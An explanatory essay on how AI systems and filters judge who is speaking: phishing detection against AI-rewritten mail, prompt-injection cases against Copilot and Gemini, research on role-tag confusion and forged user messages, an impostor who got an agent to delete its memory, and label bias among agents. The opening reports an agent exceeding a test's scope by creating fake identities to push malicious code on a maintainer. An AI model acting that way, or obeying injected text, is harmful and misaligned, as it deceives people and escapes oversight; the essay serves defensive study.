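A model can also invent supporters for itself. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, but the maintainer refused. The target was a person, so this was not a case of a machine trusting apparent humans.

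AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and it found no resulting harm. Across 122 runs with seven models, it identified 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. But nobody had told the agent to invent people. If the project had used software that accepted a change after enough accounts approved it, the invented supporters' approvals would have counted unless the software also checked who was behind the accounts.

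## Email filters and assistants that judge a message by its writing

An email filter often has to judge a single message from a sender it has never seen, and the wording is one of the few things it can examine. A review site, by contrast, can compare thousands of accounts. Email filters usually run other checks before they look at the wording, but those checks prove less than their names suggest.

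### What each check proves

Suppose a company receives an email that appears to come from a supplier and contains a link for paying an overdue invoice. The company's mail server first checks the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, using three standards:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) compares the server that sent the message with a list of servers that the domain's owner allows to send its mail.
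- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses a cryptographic signature to confirm that the signing domain vouches for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the visible "From" address matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and tells the receiving server what the domain's owner wants done with messages that fail.

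A pass shows that the message was authorized by the domain in its sender's address, but not that a person wrote it or that the sender is honest. Automated receipts pass. So do messages from a fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from the supplier's and sets up all three standards correctly, or from a thief who has taken over the supplier's real account.

The filter also looks up the sender's reputation and compares any links with lists of known malicious sites. A good result means that nobody has reported the sender or link yet, so a newly registered domain can also get one. A classifier then estimates how closely the text resembles earlier fraud.

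### Why clumsy writing was useful evidence

One of the simplest text classifiers, naive Bayes, applies the odds calculation used earlier for CAPTCHAs to each word:

**odds of phishing = odds before reading × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …**

A word's likelihood ratio is how many times as common the word is in phishing as in legitimate mail. Multiplying the ratios assumes that words occur independently, which isn't true, but the method often works well enough.

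Say one message in ten is phishing, so the odds start at 1 to 9. If "urgent" is ten times as common in phishing and a misspelled "acount" five times as common, a message with both has odds of 50 to 9, or a probability of 0.85. A rewritten message might say "account update" instead. If that phrase is only twice as common in phishing, the odds are 2 to 9 and the probability is 0.18. (These figures are illustrative, and they ignore the evidence from words that are absent.)

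In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) say that bad grammar and spelling were clear signs of phishing before language models. They cite a classifier built on such errors that reached 97% accuracy. But attackers also misspell words on purpose to hide them from filters, so Kulal and colleagues correct the spelling and separate run-together words before classifying a message. One of their classifiers recognised only 16% of the altered messages that had evaded it, while a version with these corrections recognised 94%. But on unaltered mail, the corrections lowered the accuracy of their best classifier from 95.4% to 94.3%, perhaps because they also removed errors that helped identify phishing.

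Repetition also helped filters, because when a fraudster sends the same text to a million people, the first few reports can help a filter stop the rest. A language model can word every copy differently at almost no cost. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 3.8 million phishing emails reported from June 2025 to June 2026 for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*. After they removed exact duplicates and incomplete messages, 2.9 million remained, so a filter that recognised only exact copies would have missed most of them. This doesn't prove that AI wrote the variations, since a simple program can also change a name or an invoice number.

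### The same messages before and after rewriting

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, measured how rewriting phishing emails affects filters' accuracy. They took 600 phishing and 600 legitimate emails from an older research collection and had GPT-4o rewrite the subject and body of the phishing ones in a calmer, more professional tone, leaving the sender unchanged. In one version they gave the model only an instruction, and in the other they added three examples. The table shows the share of all 1,200 messages that each filter classified correctly. Proofpoint is a commercial filter and SpamAssassin is an open-source one.

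| Filter | Original phishing | Rewritten from an instruction | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 96.8% | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Proofpoint | 96.2% | 92.7% | 88.6% |
| SpamAssassin | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 93.8% | 89.8% | 81.4% |

These averages understate the change, because half the messages were legitimate and stayed the same. Gmail's drop of about nine points came entirely from phishing. It missed 11 of the 600 phishing messages before rewriting and 117 afterwards.

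Gmail and Proofpoint may do better against real attacks. Afane and colleagues sent the test messages from their own accounts, so the messages didn't come from a fraudster's servers or from a sender with a bad reputation. The filters have also had two years to adapt. On a second collection, mostly longer financial scams, rewriting with examples reduced accuracy less, and Proofpoint's fell only from 95.9% to 93.0%.

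In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a broader review, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw on 56 papers about phishing messages written by language models and test ten detectors, five from universities and five from industry. They score the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-written messages than on human-written ones. The best, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. But the two groups of messages came from different collections, so AI authorship may not explain the whole gap.

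Chen and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, applying three rewriting methods to the same 1,600 phishing messages. A detector called ScamLLM scored 0.57 when the method mostly swapped words for synonyms, but 0.01 when a language model rewrote the messages more freely. SpamAssassin's score instead rose from 0.23 to 0.42. Results also depended on the language model. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. XGBoost's overall score on those messages was still only 0.20, which suggests that it also flagged a lot of legitimate mail. An accuracy figure for "AI-written phishing" therefore means little without the model and method that produced the text.

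Stronger detectors may not have this weakness. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used AI to turn 3,300 real emails into 19,800 variants that differed in length and in the organisations they named. Qwen-2.5-72B classified the variants less accurately than the originals, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was up to two points more accurate on them. Each variant kept the purpose of its original, and a model that can identify that purpose depends less on wording. Relatedly, Chen and colleagues found that the phishing messages one leading detector missed and another caught contained fewer urgent phrases and fewer requests to log in or submit information, though their general style was no more conversational.

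### Retrained detectors and twenty-year-old mail

Developers can also add AI-written messages to a detector's training data. When Afane and colleagues did this, the accuracy of one simple classifier on rewritten phishing rose by about 13 points to 94.4%. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain with ModernBERT, a compact language model. When trained on ordinary mail, it correctly classified 99.2% of ordinary messages but only 87.3% of AI-written ones. When trained and tested on a mixture of the two, it reached 99.0%.

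The mixed test may have been too easy. Many of the AI-written messages were paraphrases of human ones, so an original could have been in the training data while its paraphrase was in the test data. The AI-written messages in both sets also came from the same process, and the results from Chen and colleagues give little reason to expect the same accuracy on text from another model.

Kulal and colleagues report 94.26% accuracy for a detector meant to withstand AI-written phishing, but they tested it on existing emails, not ones they had generated with AI. The legitimate messages were internal emails from the energy company Enron from 2001 and 2002, while the phishing dated from 2015 to 2024. A classifier could do well on this test partly by learning how office mail has changed since 2002.

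The 94.26% accuracy also looks better than it is, because five-sixths of the messages were legitimate and a filter that let everything through would have scored 83%. The detector caught 93% of the phishing messages, but only 77% of the messages it flagged were phishing, which means it flagged about 5.5% of the legitimate mail. If one message in 100 were phishing, in 10,000 messages it would catch 93 of the 100 phishing messages and flag about 545 legitimate ones.

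The researchers tested the detector on 88 AI-written phishing messages, which they had selected from about 300 as convincing enough. The best version caught all 88, but this test included no legitimate messages, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored the same.

Real phishing also looks different from the plain text in these tests. In the collection studied by Park and colleagues, 73.0% of messages asked the reader to follow a link, and about 5% included a PDF. The scam's story was often in the PDF instead of the message body, which left little for a text filter to analyze. Most of the PDFs were invoices that impersonated a company and asked the reader to make contact offline, for example by telephone. Requests for offline contact made up 6.7% of the requests in invoice-themed phishing in 2015 and 46.9% in 2025. If the message gives only a phone number, the filter has no link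 to check either.

The labels in old email collections can be wrong. Toth and colleagues looked into one email labeled as phishing that Gemini kept classifying as something else, and found that it was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

### When an honest sender uses AI

Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. How useful those signs are for detecting phishing depends on how often they also appear in honest mail. If 40% of honest messages showed them, they would be only about twice as common in phishing, and finding them in a message with a 1% chance of being phishing would raise that chance to about 2%. A filter that blocked every message with these signs would therefore mostly block honest senders, such as people who had used a chatbot to improve their English.

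AI also makes legitimate mail resemble phishing in less obvious ways. Chen and colleagues used a model to score messages for persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or attempts to be likeable. Among human-written messages, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail. When AI wrote the messages, phishing scores rose on most combinations of techniques, but legitimate messages' scores usually rose more, so the difference that detectors could use shrank or reversed.

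The small detector built by Eskandarian and colleagues may have made this mistake. When they trained it on ordinary mail and tested it on the AI-written set, it still caught 98% of the phishing. But judging by the reported accuracy, precision and recall, its false alarms rose from about 2% of legitimate messages to about 18%. It is unclear how many of those legitimate messages were written by AI, so something else about them could have caused the false alarms.

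Models can avoid this error. Six of every seven legitimate messages in the Toth study were AI-written variants, and Qwen called only 29 legitimate messages phishing. Gemini, which missed far less phishing, wrongly flagged 398. That number fell to 215 when it could also see the sender, links and attachment names. Part of this improvement came from the test's design. The researchers used AI to fill in many of the missing details, limiting phishing to fake or look-alike domains while allowing legitimate messages to have real ones. Phishing sent from a hijacked account would come from a real domain, so it would lack that clue.

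### Assistants that read mail and can act

A filter that misclassifies a message puts it in the wrong folder. An AI assistant with access to the mailbox can do more damage, because a stranger's message may contain a prompt injection. Even researchers who only classify mail have to guard against this. When Park and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to label their collection, they told it not to follow any instructions in the messages.

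How an assistant judges mail also depends heavily on its setup. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that decided for themselves whether emails were phishing. Under some standing instructions that the researchers had optimised to cause mistakes, the agents failed more than 97% of the time, compared with about 9 to 20% for people in phishing simulations. The operator writes those instructions, so 97% is a worst case for a badly configured agent rather than the success rate a stranger could expect.

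In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's email, files and chats. An attacker only had to send one email, and the user didn't have to click on anything. If the user later asked Copilot a question about work, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions and send confidential data to an outside server.

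Microsoft already had a classifier to catch instructions meant for Copilot. Aim's email got past it because it read like ordinary guidance for a human recipient and didn't mention an AI. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

Calendar invitations can carry instructions too, and many calendars accept them from strangers. Two months after the Copilot disclosure, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach showed this with Google's Gemini assistant, which could read its user's calendar and control devices in the home. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read an invitation from the researchers and treated part of its text as a command. In their demonstrations, it turned off lights, opened shutters and switched on a boiler.

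The researchers had warned Google in February. Google improved its detection of such instructions and made Gemini ask for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions. Unlike a classifier, a confirmation request doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording, but it only helps if the user reads it before agreeing.

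## Language models that infer who is speaking from how the text sounds

A language model has no separate channel for each speaker. Software joins all of its input into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier replies and any web pages or emails it has fetched. When Gemini followed instructions in a calendar invitation and switched on a boiler, the invitation and the user's question were parts of the same sequence.

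The software that runs a language model adds role tags to its input to show whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web browser or a mail search. When an agent opens a web page, the software tags the whole page as tool output, including any sentences that look like requests.

### How tags came to carry authority

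Role tags began as a formatting trick. Language models from around 2020 continued whatever text they received, so a model given "What is 1+1?" might reply "What is 2+2?" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). People got answers by typing labels that formatted the text as a dialogue between a questioner and an assistant. Developers later replaced the typed labels with tags that only their own software could add.

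Developers then also used the tags to set which instructions take priority. Models learn this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, in training. System instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in tool output. A model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a request for a bank transfer, the model should report the request without making the transfer.

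Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that an attacker can't forge a role tag by typing one, because real tags are special tokens and the same characters in a web page turn into ordinary tokens. A model, even a tiny one with two layers, could therefore always identify who is speaking by looking back to the last special token and reading the role name after it.

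Training doesn't force a model to use role tags to identify who is speaking. In ordinary conversations, requests carry user tags and raw data carry tool tags, so a model that judges by the wording is nearly always right. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to tell system text from user text often relied on two shortcuts, the type of task and how close the text was to the beginning of the input.

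### Reading the role from inside the model

Ye and colleagues wanted to know which signal models use, so they built role probes, classifiers that read a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes each token. They trained the probes on 250 passages of web text for each model, wrapping every passage in each of the tags in turn. Because the words were identical, only the tag could explain a difference in the hidden states. A probe trained on real conversations could have learned to recognise questions instead of user tags, since the two usually occur together.

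The probe is linear, which means that it gives each role a score by multiplying the numbers in the hidden state by learned weights and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability for the user role, which the paper calls "Userness", is

**Userness = e^(user score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all roles**

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With correct tags, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role. Without any tags, it scored 83%. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role. The probes had learned only the effect of tags, so the style of the reasoning must have had the same internal effect as a reasoning tag, and this effect must have been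 stronger than that of the user tag.

The next test used 200 real conversations and four open models. It compared user messages in their correct tags with the same messages in tool tags, as if they had come from a web page.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
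| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. Userness in tool tags would be close to zero if the tags determined it. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that a model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, regardless of its role tag.

Like style, a text's position can mislead a model about who is speaking. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of a conversation scored nearly 100% for the system role, while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

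These results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the largest commercial models may differ. A linear probe can find only distinctions that a weighted sum can capture. A Userness of 87.6% is a classifier's estimate of the tag, not the chance that the model will obey, so Ye and colleagues had to observe an agent's behavior to connect the two.

### From sounding like the user to being obeyed

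In an experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a Wikipedia article that contained a hidden command to upload a file of simulated passwords. The command's wording stayed the same, but the text around it had 212 variants. Some named the user as the speaker, others named a tool or the assistant, and others imitated the formatting that various models use. In 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed the command 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

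Variants that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Userness also predicted success among variants that named the same speaker. In the paper's statistical model, a 10-percentage-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601).

The useful result is that the success rate rose steeply with Userness. Attackers could not expect a 70% success rate in general, because all 1,000 trials used one command and one model, gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to fool. In an earlier test of six models, plain injected commands succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other five.

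Ye and colleagues also found that a model could trust text imitating its own reasoning the way it trusts the reasoning itself, though they write in an informal account of the work that the leading closed models now mostly resist this.

### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, called the paper fascinating. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", took it as bad news for anyone hoping models could keep trusted and untrusted text apart, but neither he nor Schneier tested its findings.

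Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated the main experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. But he doubted that the probes had found the cause. He compared them to a thermometer, which can predict who is ill even though cooling it would not cure them.

To check, Mogford changed the model's hidden states directly and left the text alone. Pushing them along the probe's direction for reasoning changed the probe's reading but hardly affected whether attacks succeeded. Pushing them along a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones hardly affected the outcome either, so the method was too weak for the first result to count against the theory. A stronger method, replacing the hidden states for the whole injected passage, cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the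 same size lowered it just as much. With only 16 harmful questions and one model, he left the matter unresolved.

Ye, commenting as charlescye, replied that the probe is a measuring instrument and that the causal claim doesn't depend on whether the probe's direction is the one that drives behaviour. The claim rests on the agent trials, which varied only the text around a fixed command. Ye argues that if both this text and real tags can change something, and that something makes the model comply, it must be the role or part of it.

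The researchers picked the surrounding text at random, so it must have caused the differences in success. That it did so by raising Userness is an assumption, because the same text could also have separately made the command stand out from the article around it.

A later steering experiment supports Ye. It used the difference between the model's hidden states when a command was labelled as the user's and when the same command was labelled as a tool's. Adding that difference to the tool-labelled command raised the agent's obedience from almost zero to nearly 80%, with 50 trials at each steering strength, and subtracting it from the user-labelled command lowered obedience to almost zero. This is the best evidence so far that the internal role matters, although the difference may also include other things that distinguish the two labels.

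Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) add a reason for caution about probes in *Readable Before Actionable*. They gave two small open models commands that the user wanted either carried out or merely summarised, with and without quotation marks. Their probe could tell the two cases apart even when the quotation marks were misleading. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 for both models, while a classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51. So these models represented whether the user had authorised a command, at least when the request made that clear.

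But a probe can read a role accurately at layers where changing it doesn't affect the model's next action. In one model, Yu and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state along the role direction with the same part from a prompt that called for a different tool. This never changed the model's choice of tool between layers 8 and 16, but it did in 82 to 98% of cases between layers 18 and 22.

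Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two newer open models, with 2,000 attacks on each. The probe separated harmless inputs from successful attacks better than from failed ones. On the same scale, it scored 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones on Qwen3.6, and 0.80 and 0.76 on Gemma 4. This fits the theory only loosely because the probe measured resemblance to system text instead of user text. A method that tracks how far the model's attention shifts away from the original task identified successful attacks better, scoring 0.95 and 0.89. Gupta and Tembey work for a company that sells AI security.

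### How newer models fare

Commercial models have become harder to hijack with familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues cite a test from May 2026 in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4. They suspect that models learn to recognise known attacks without learning to recognise roles. A model that has learned to distrust requests to upload files may resist a hidden command to do so, but it may also refuse the same request from its real user.

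Edelman and colleagues measured role confusion in newer models more directly. They used AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which agents doing office tasks encounter hidden text meant to redirect them. Their forged messages copied both the wording of a user's request and the formatting around it. Because models refuse some harmful requests no matter who makes them, the researchers also had the real user make each request. The last column shows how often models obeyed the forgery relative to the real user.

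| Model | Obeyed the real user | Obeyed the forgery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Four of the six models gave a forgery inside tool output about as much authority as they gave the user. Claude Opus 5 refused most of the harmful tasks, but it refused them just as often when the user asked, so it was protected by its judgement of the task, not by knowing who was speaking. In a second test with harmless tasks, the forgeries succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

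These conditions favoured the attacker because Edelman and colleagues could insert any characters into the tool output, whereas a real mail or web tool might remove anything that resembles a tag.

The results also suggest that models combine several unreliable cues rather than relying on style alone, and that each model weighs them differently. In another experiment, models had to judge whether a snippet came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when only the content was misleading but often failed when the formatting was forged, even around random web text. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

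Training can move the weakness from one cue to another. Edelman and colleagues trained a miniature model to ignore user-like wording in tool output. It began to rely on formatting instead, but did not distinguish real tags from imitations. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open model, against one of two kinds of deception at a time. It became very good at resisting that kind but improved little or not at all against the other.

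Role probes may be more useful as alarms. The software adds the role tags itself, so it always has the true role of each passage and can raise an alarm when the probe's reading disagrees, for instance when the probe classifies part of a web page as the user's words. Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on conversations made of random tokens, and the probes separated clean inputs from forgeries almost perfectly. Asking the model who wrote a passage also worked, except when the forged text included instructions on how to answer. The probes can't detect an injection that persuades the model without impersonating anyone.

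### A user need not be a person

Ye and colleagues measured whether text sounded like the user. None of these probes measures whether text sounds human, which is easy to confuse with sounding like the user because most users have been people. In Ye and colleagues' test on four models, people wrote all the user messages and the models wrote all the replies. Text that sounded like a user was therefore always human-written, so the test can't show whether the models responded to text sounding like a user or to text sounding human.

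A passage can gain a user's authority without sounding any more human, as the agent trials partly show. Many of the variants with the highest Userness imitated the computer formatting around a user's message, which people don't normally type. Edelman and colleagues also fooled models by putting forged formatting around random web text.

Models can also mistake their own text for a user's. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real instruction, even though no attacker is involved.

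Some evidence suggests, however, that a human tone can help. Ye and colleagues mention that praise and swearing also made injected commands seem more like the user's, but they give no figures. Swearing worked especially well if the real user had sworn earlier, so the effect seems to come more from resembling that particular user than from resembling people in general.

A direct test of whether models trust humanness itself would put four versions of a command into tool output, varying whether a person or a program wrote it and whether it was phrased like a request or a report. If models obeyed the human-written versions more often than the program-written ones with the same phrasing, that would show they do. None of the experiments described here ran this test. The evidence supports the narrower claim that models give authority to text with features typical of users, some of which are also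 typical of people.

A detector of human writing would therefore work as poorly here as it does against fake reviews. It would also block legitimate requests from software, such as a business program that has a model sort incoming invoices overnight.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. As The Decoder summarises, its three kinds of "principal", meaning parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Whether someone counts as a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are, so a user can be another AI agent. An agent whose report reaches Claude as a search result or tool output is not a principal, and Claude should treat any instructions in the report as information.

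The instruction hierarchy likewise ranks text by role and makes no exception for human-written text. Both sets of rules therefore correctly base trust on authority. But a model can follow them only if it can tell which role a message came from, and Claude Opus 5 obeyed forged commands as often as real ones in the AgentDojo test.

### The impostor who changed his name to Chris

An agent that read the tags perfectly still wouldn't know which person was speaking. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent has to work that out. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, could run commands on their own computers and talked to people on the chat service Discord.

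One of them, called Ash, ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred him to Chris, so he changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel.

Anyone can copy a Discord display name, but each account also has a user ID that stays the same when the name changes. Ash noticed that the ID didn't match and refused again.

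The impostor then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its own suspicions there. According to Shapira and colleagues, it inferred that the impostor was the owner mainly from the display name and conversational tone, and made no further check. It complied with a request to shut down and, on his instructions, deleted the files that held its memory, its settings and its records of the people it dealt with. He also renamed Ash and reassigned administrative access to it.

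This is one success against one agent, so it doesn't establish a failure rate. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before somebody succeeded. In another case, an agent refused more than 14 attempts to gain authority with fake system tags, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Resisting one kind of false credential evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

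Chris and the impostor were both human, so both would have passed a test of humanness. Role tags would probably not have helped either, because they separate users from tools, and Ash took messages from its owner and from strangers over the same chat service. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish instructions from data, since both reach it as tokens. That fairly describes Ash's position in the new channel, where nothing in its instructions tied its owner to a particular account, but it is too strong for text with real role tags, which mark the difference even if models read them badly.

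Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's user ID to the agent's standing instructions so that it can make the same check in every channel. A small program outside the model could also compare the IDs without considering tone. Either fix would have stopped this impostor, but not someone who had taken over the owner's account, because the user ID would still match.

Two other agents in the study, Doug and Mira, faced such a claim when a researcher emailed them to say that he was their real owner and that someone had stolen his Discord account. The claim was false, and both agents rejected it. To make sure, they asked the Discord account whether it still belonged to their owner and accepted its assurance that it did, although a thief would have given the same answer.

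## Systems that trust machines more than people

Software often labels the source of a text, so a language model doesn't always have to guess who wrote it from how it sounds. A program that compares two diagnoses may label one as a doctor's and the other as an algorithm's, and an agent that assigns work may see a list of its helpers' names. In experiments with such labels, some models have shown a slight preference for people and others a strong preference for algorithms, so models don't all trust people more. One social network required accounts to prove that they were machines.

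### The same statements under different names

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral. The four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the US, to an unnamed large language model (LLM), or to one of the four models by name.

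Labeling a statement as written by an LLM lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, compared with no label. Labeling it as written by "a person" also lowered agreement, but by less. For o3-mini, both labels raised agreement by nearly the same amount, 0.67 points for a person and 0.60 for an LLM.

These shifts are statistically significant because each model gave 4,800 ratings per condition, but a change of less than one point would rarely alter a decision. The design may understate the effect, because average agreement without a label was already above 90%, which left little room for a human label to raise it. Models also wrote all the statements, so the label "a person" was always false and may not have matched their style.

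Nationality mattered far more than humanness. When the label was "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement was about 6 points lower overall than with no label, and 24 points lower on politics and international relations. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was labelled "a person" and 0% when the label was "a person from China". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were judging whether the opinion fitted its supposed author. If so, the label changed the question the models were answering, which is a different fault from trusting one kind of author too much.

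### What models say and whom they back

A model can agree with an opinion without having to act on it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compares what models say about trust with whom they choose to rely on.

In one experiment, eight models from 2024 rated, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, from diagnosing a disease to recommending music. The prompts didn't mention how well either performed. All eight models gave the human experts higher average ratings, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B). Some of the gap came from the wording, which compared "a cardiologist" with "an algorithm". The gap narrowed but remained when the researchers described the algorithm as an expert too, and it widened when they called it an LLM agent.

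The models behaved differently when they had to choose between a human expert and an algorithm. In another experiment, covering six of the tasks, each prompt showed ten past predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes. One was right about 90% of the time and the other about half the time. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on one of them to get the next prediction right.

The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have chosen the human and the algorithm equally often. The models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. The preference for the algorithm was weakest for heart disease, where the models chose it 53% of the time, chose the human 35% of the time, and expressed no preference in the rest.

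The models had enough evidence to avoid these choices. Suppose the human predictor got nine out of ten right and the algorithm got five. Someone who started with no opinion about either should be about 97% confident that the human is more accurate. Only someone who started with odds of more than 30 to 1 in favour of the algorithm should still back it. The preference also depended on the human label. When the researchers called both predictors algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference.

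In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. They summarised each set of bets with a statistical model, whose coefficients give the chance of backing the better predictor on a typical task:

**chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum of coefficients))**

For smaller models in 2024 facing a better human, the sum is −0.78, which gives 31%. The table shows the other cases.

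| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models did worse than chance when the human was the stronger predictor. The newer models nearly always followed the evidence. They still did slightly better when the algorithm was stronger, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

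The newer models' stated trust also changed. For five of the six, the average gap between the ratings for people and algorithms was no longer distinguishable from zero, while GPT-5 rated algorithms slightly higher. All six gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance would explain, though they still tended to prefer people for subjective tasks. Within about 18 months, a clear stated preference for people had disappeared and partly reversed. A safeguard that relied on that preference would have stopped working after a routine model upgrade.

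### Model names that decide who does the work

In a system of AI agents, labels distinguish one machine from another. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among other agents, called subagents, and decides which of their answers to act on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether the subagents' displayed names affect those decisions.

Each of the 1,890 tasks gave an orchestrator four subagents. One had private instructions to ignore a risk, carry out an attack or seek more authority, while the others worked faithfully for the user. In some tasks the orchestrator saw each subagent's model name. In others it saw each subagent's tier (a top model or a cheaper one), or whether the subagent came from the orchestrator's own model family. These labels could be true or swapped.

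In one example, a user asked for more disk space, and the installed cleaning tool had a script that would delete every cache folder. With the family labels swapped, the orchestrator let an outside subagent run the tool because that subagent appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own family. The subagent actually from that family only inspected the script.

The table shows how swapped labels changed the risky subagent's role across eight orchestrators.

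| Swapped label | What happened | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Orchestrator received the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | Risky response determined what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | Risky subagent received part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | Orchestrator contacted the risky subagent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels, but the design doesn't fully isolate the labels' effect. Each scenario had 63 tasks, one for each combination of seven label settings, three kinds of private instruction and three rules about how many subagents to consult. So each combination appeared with only one of the four possible line-ups of subagents. In all three of the paper's detailed before-and-after examples, the line-up changed along with the label. Some of the differences in the table may therefore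 come from the subagents rather than the labels.

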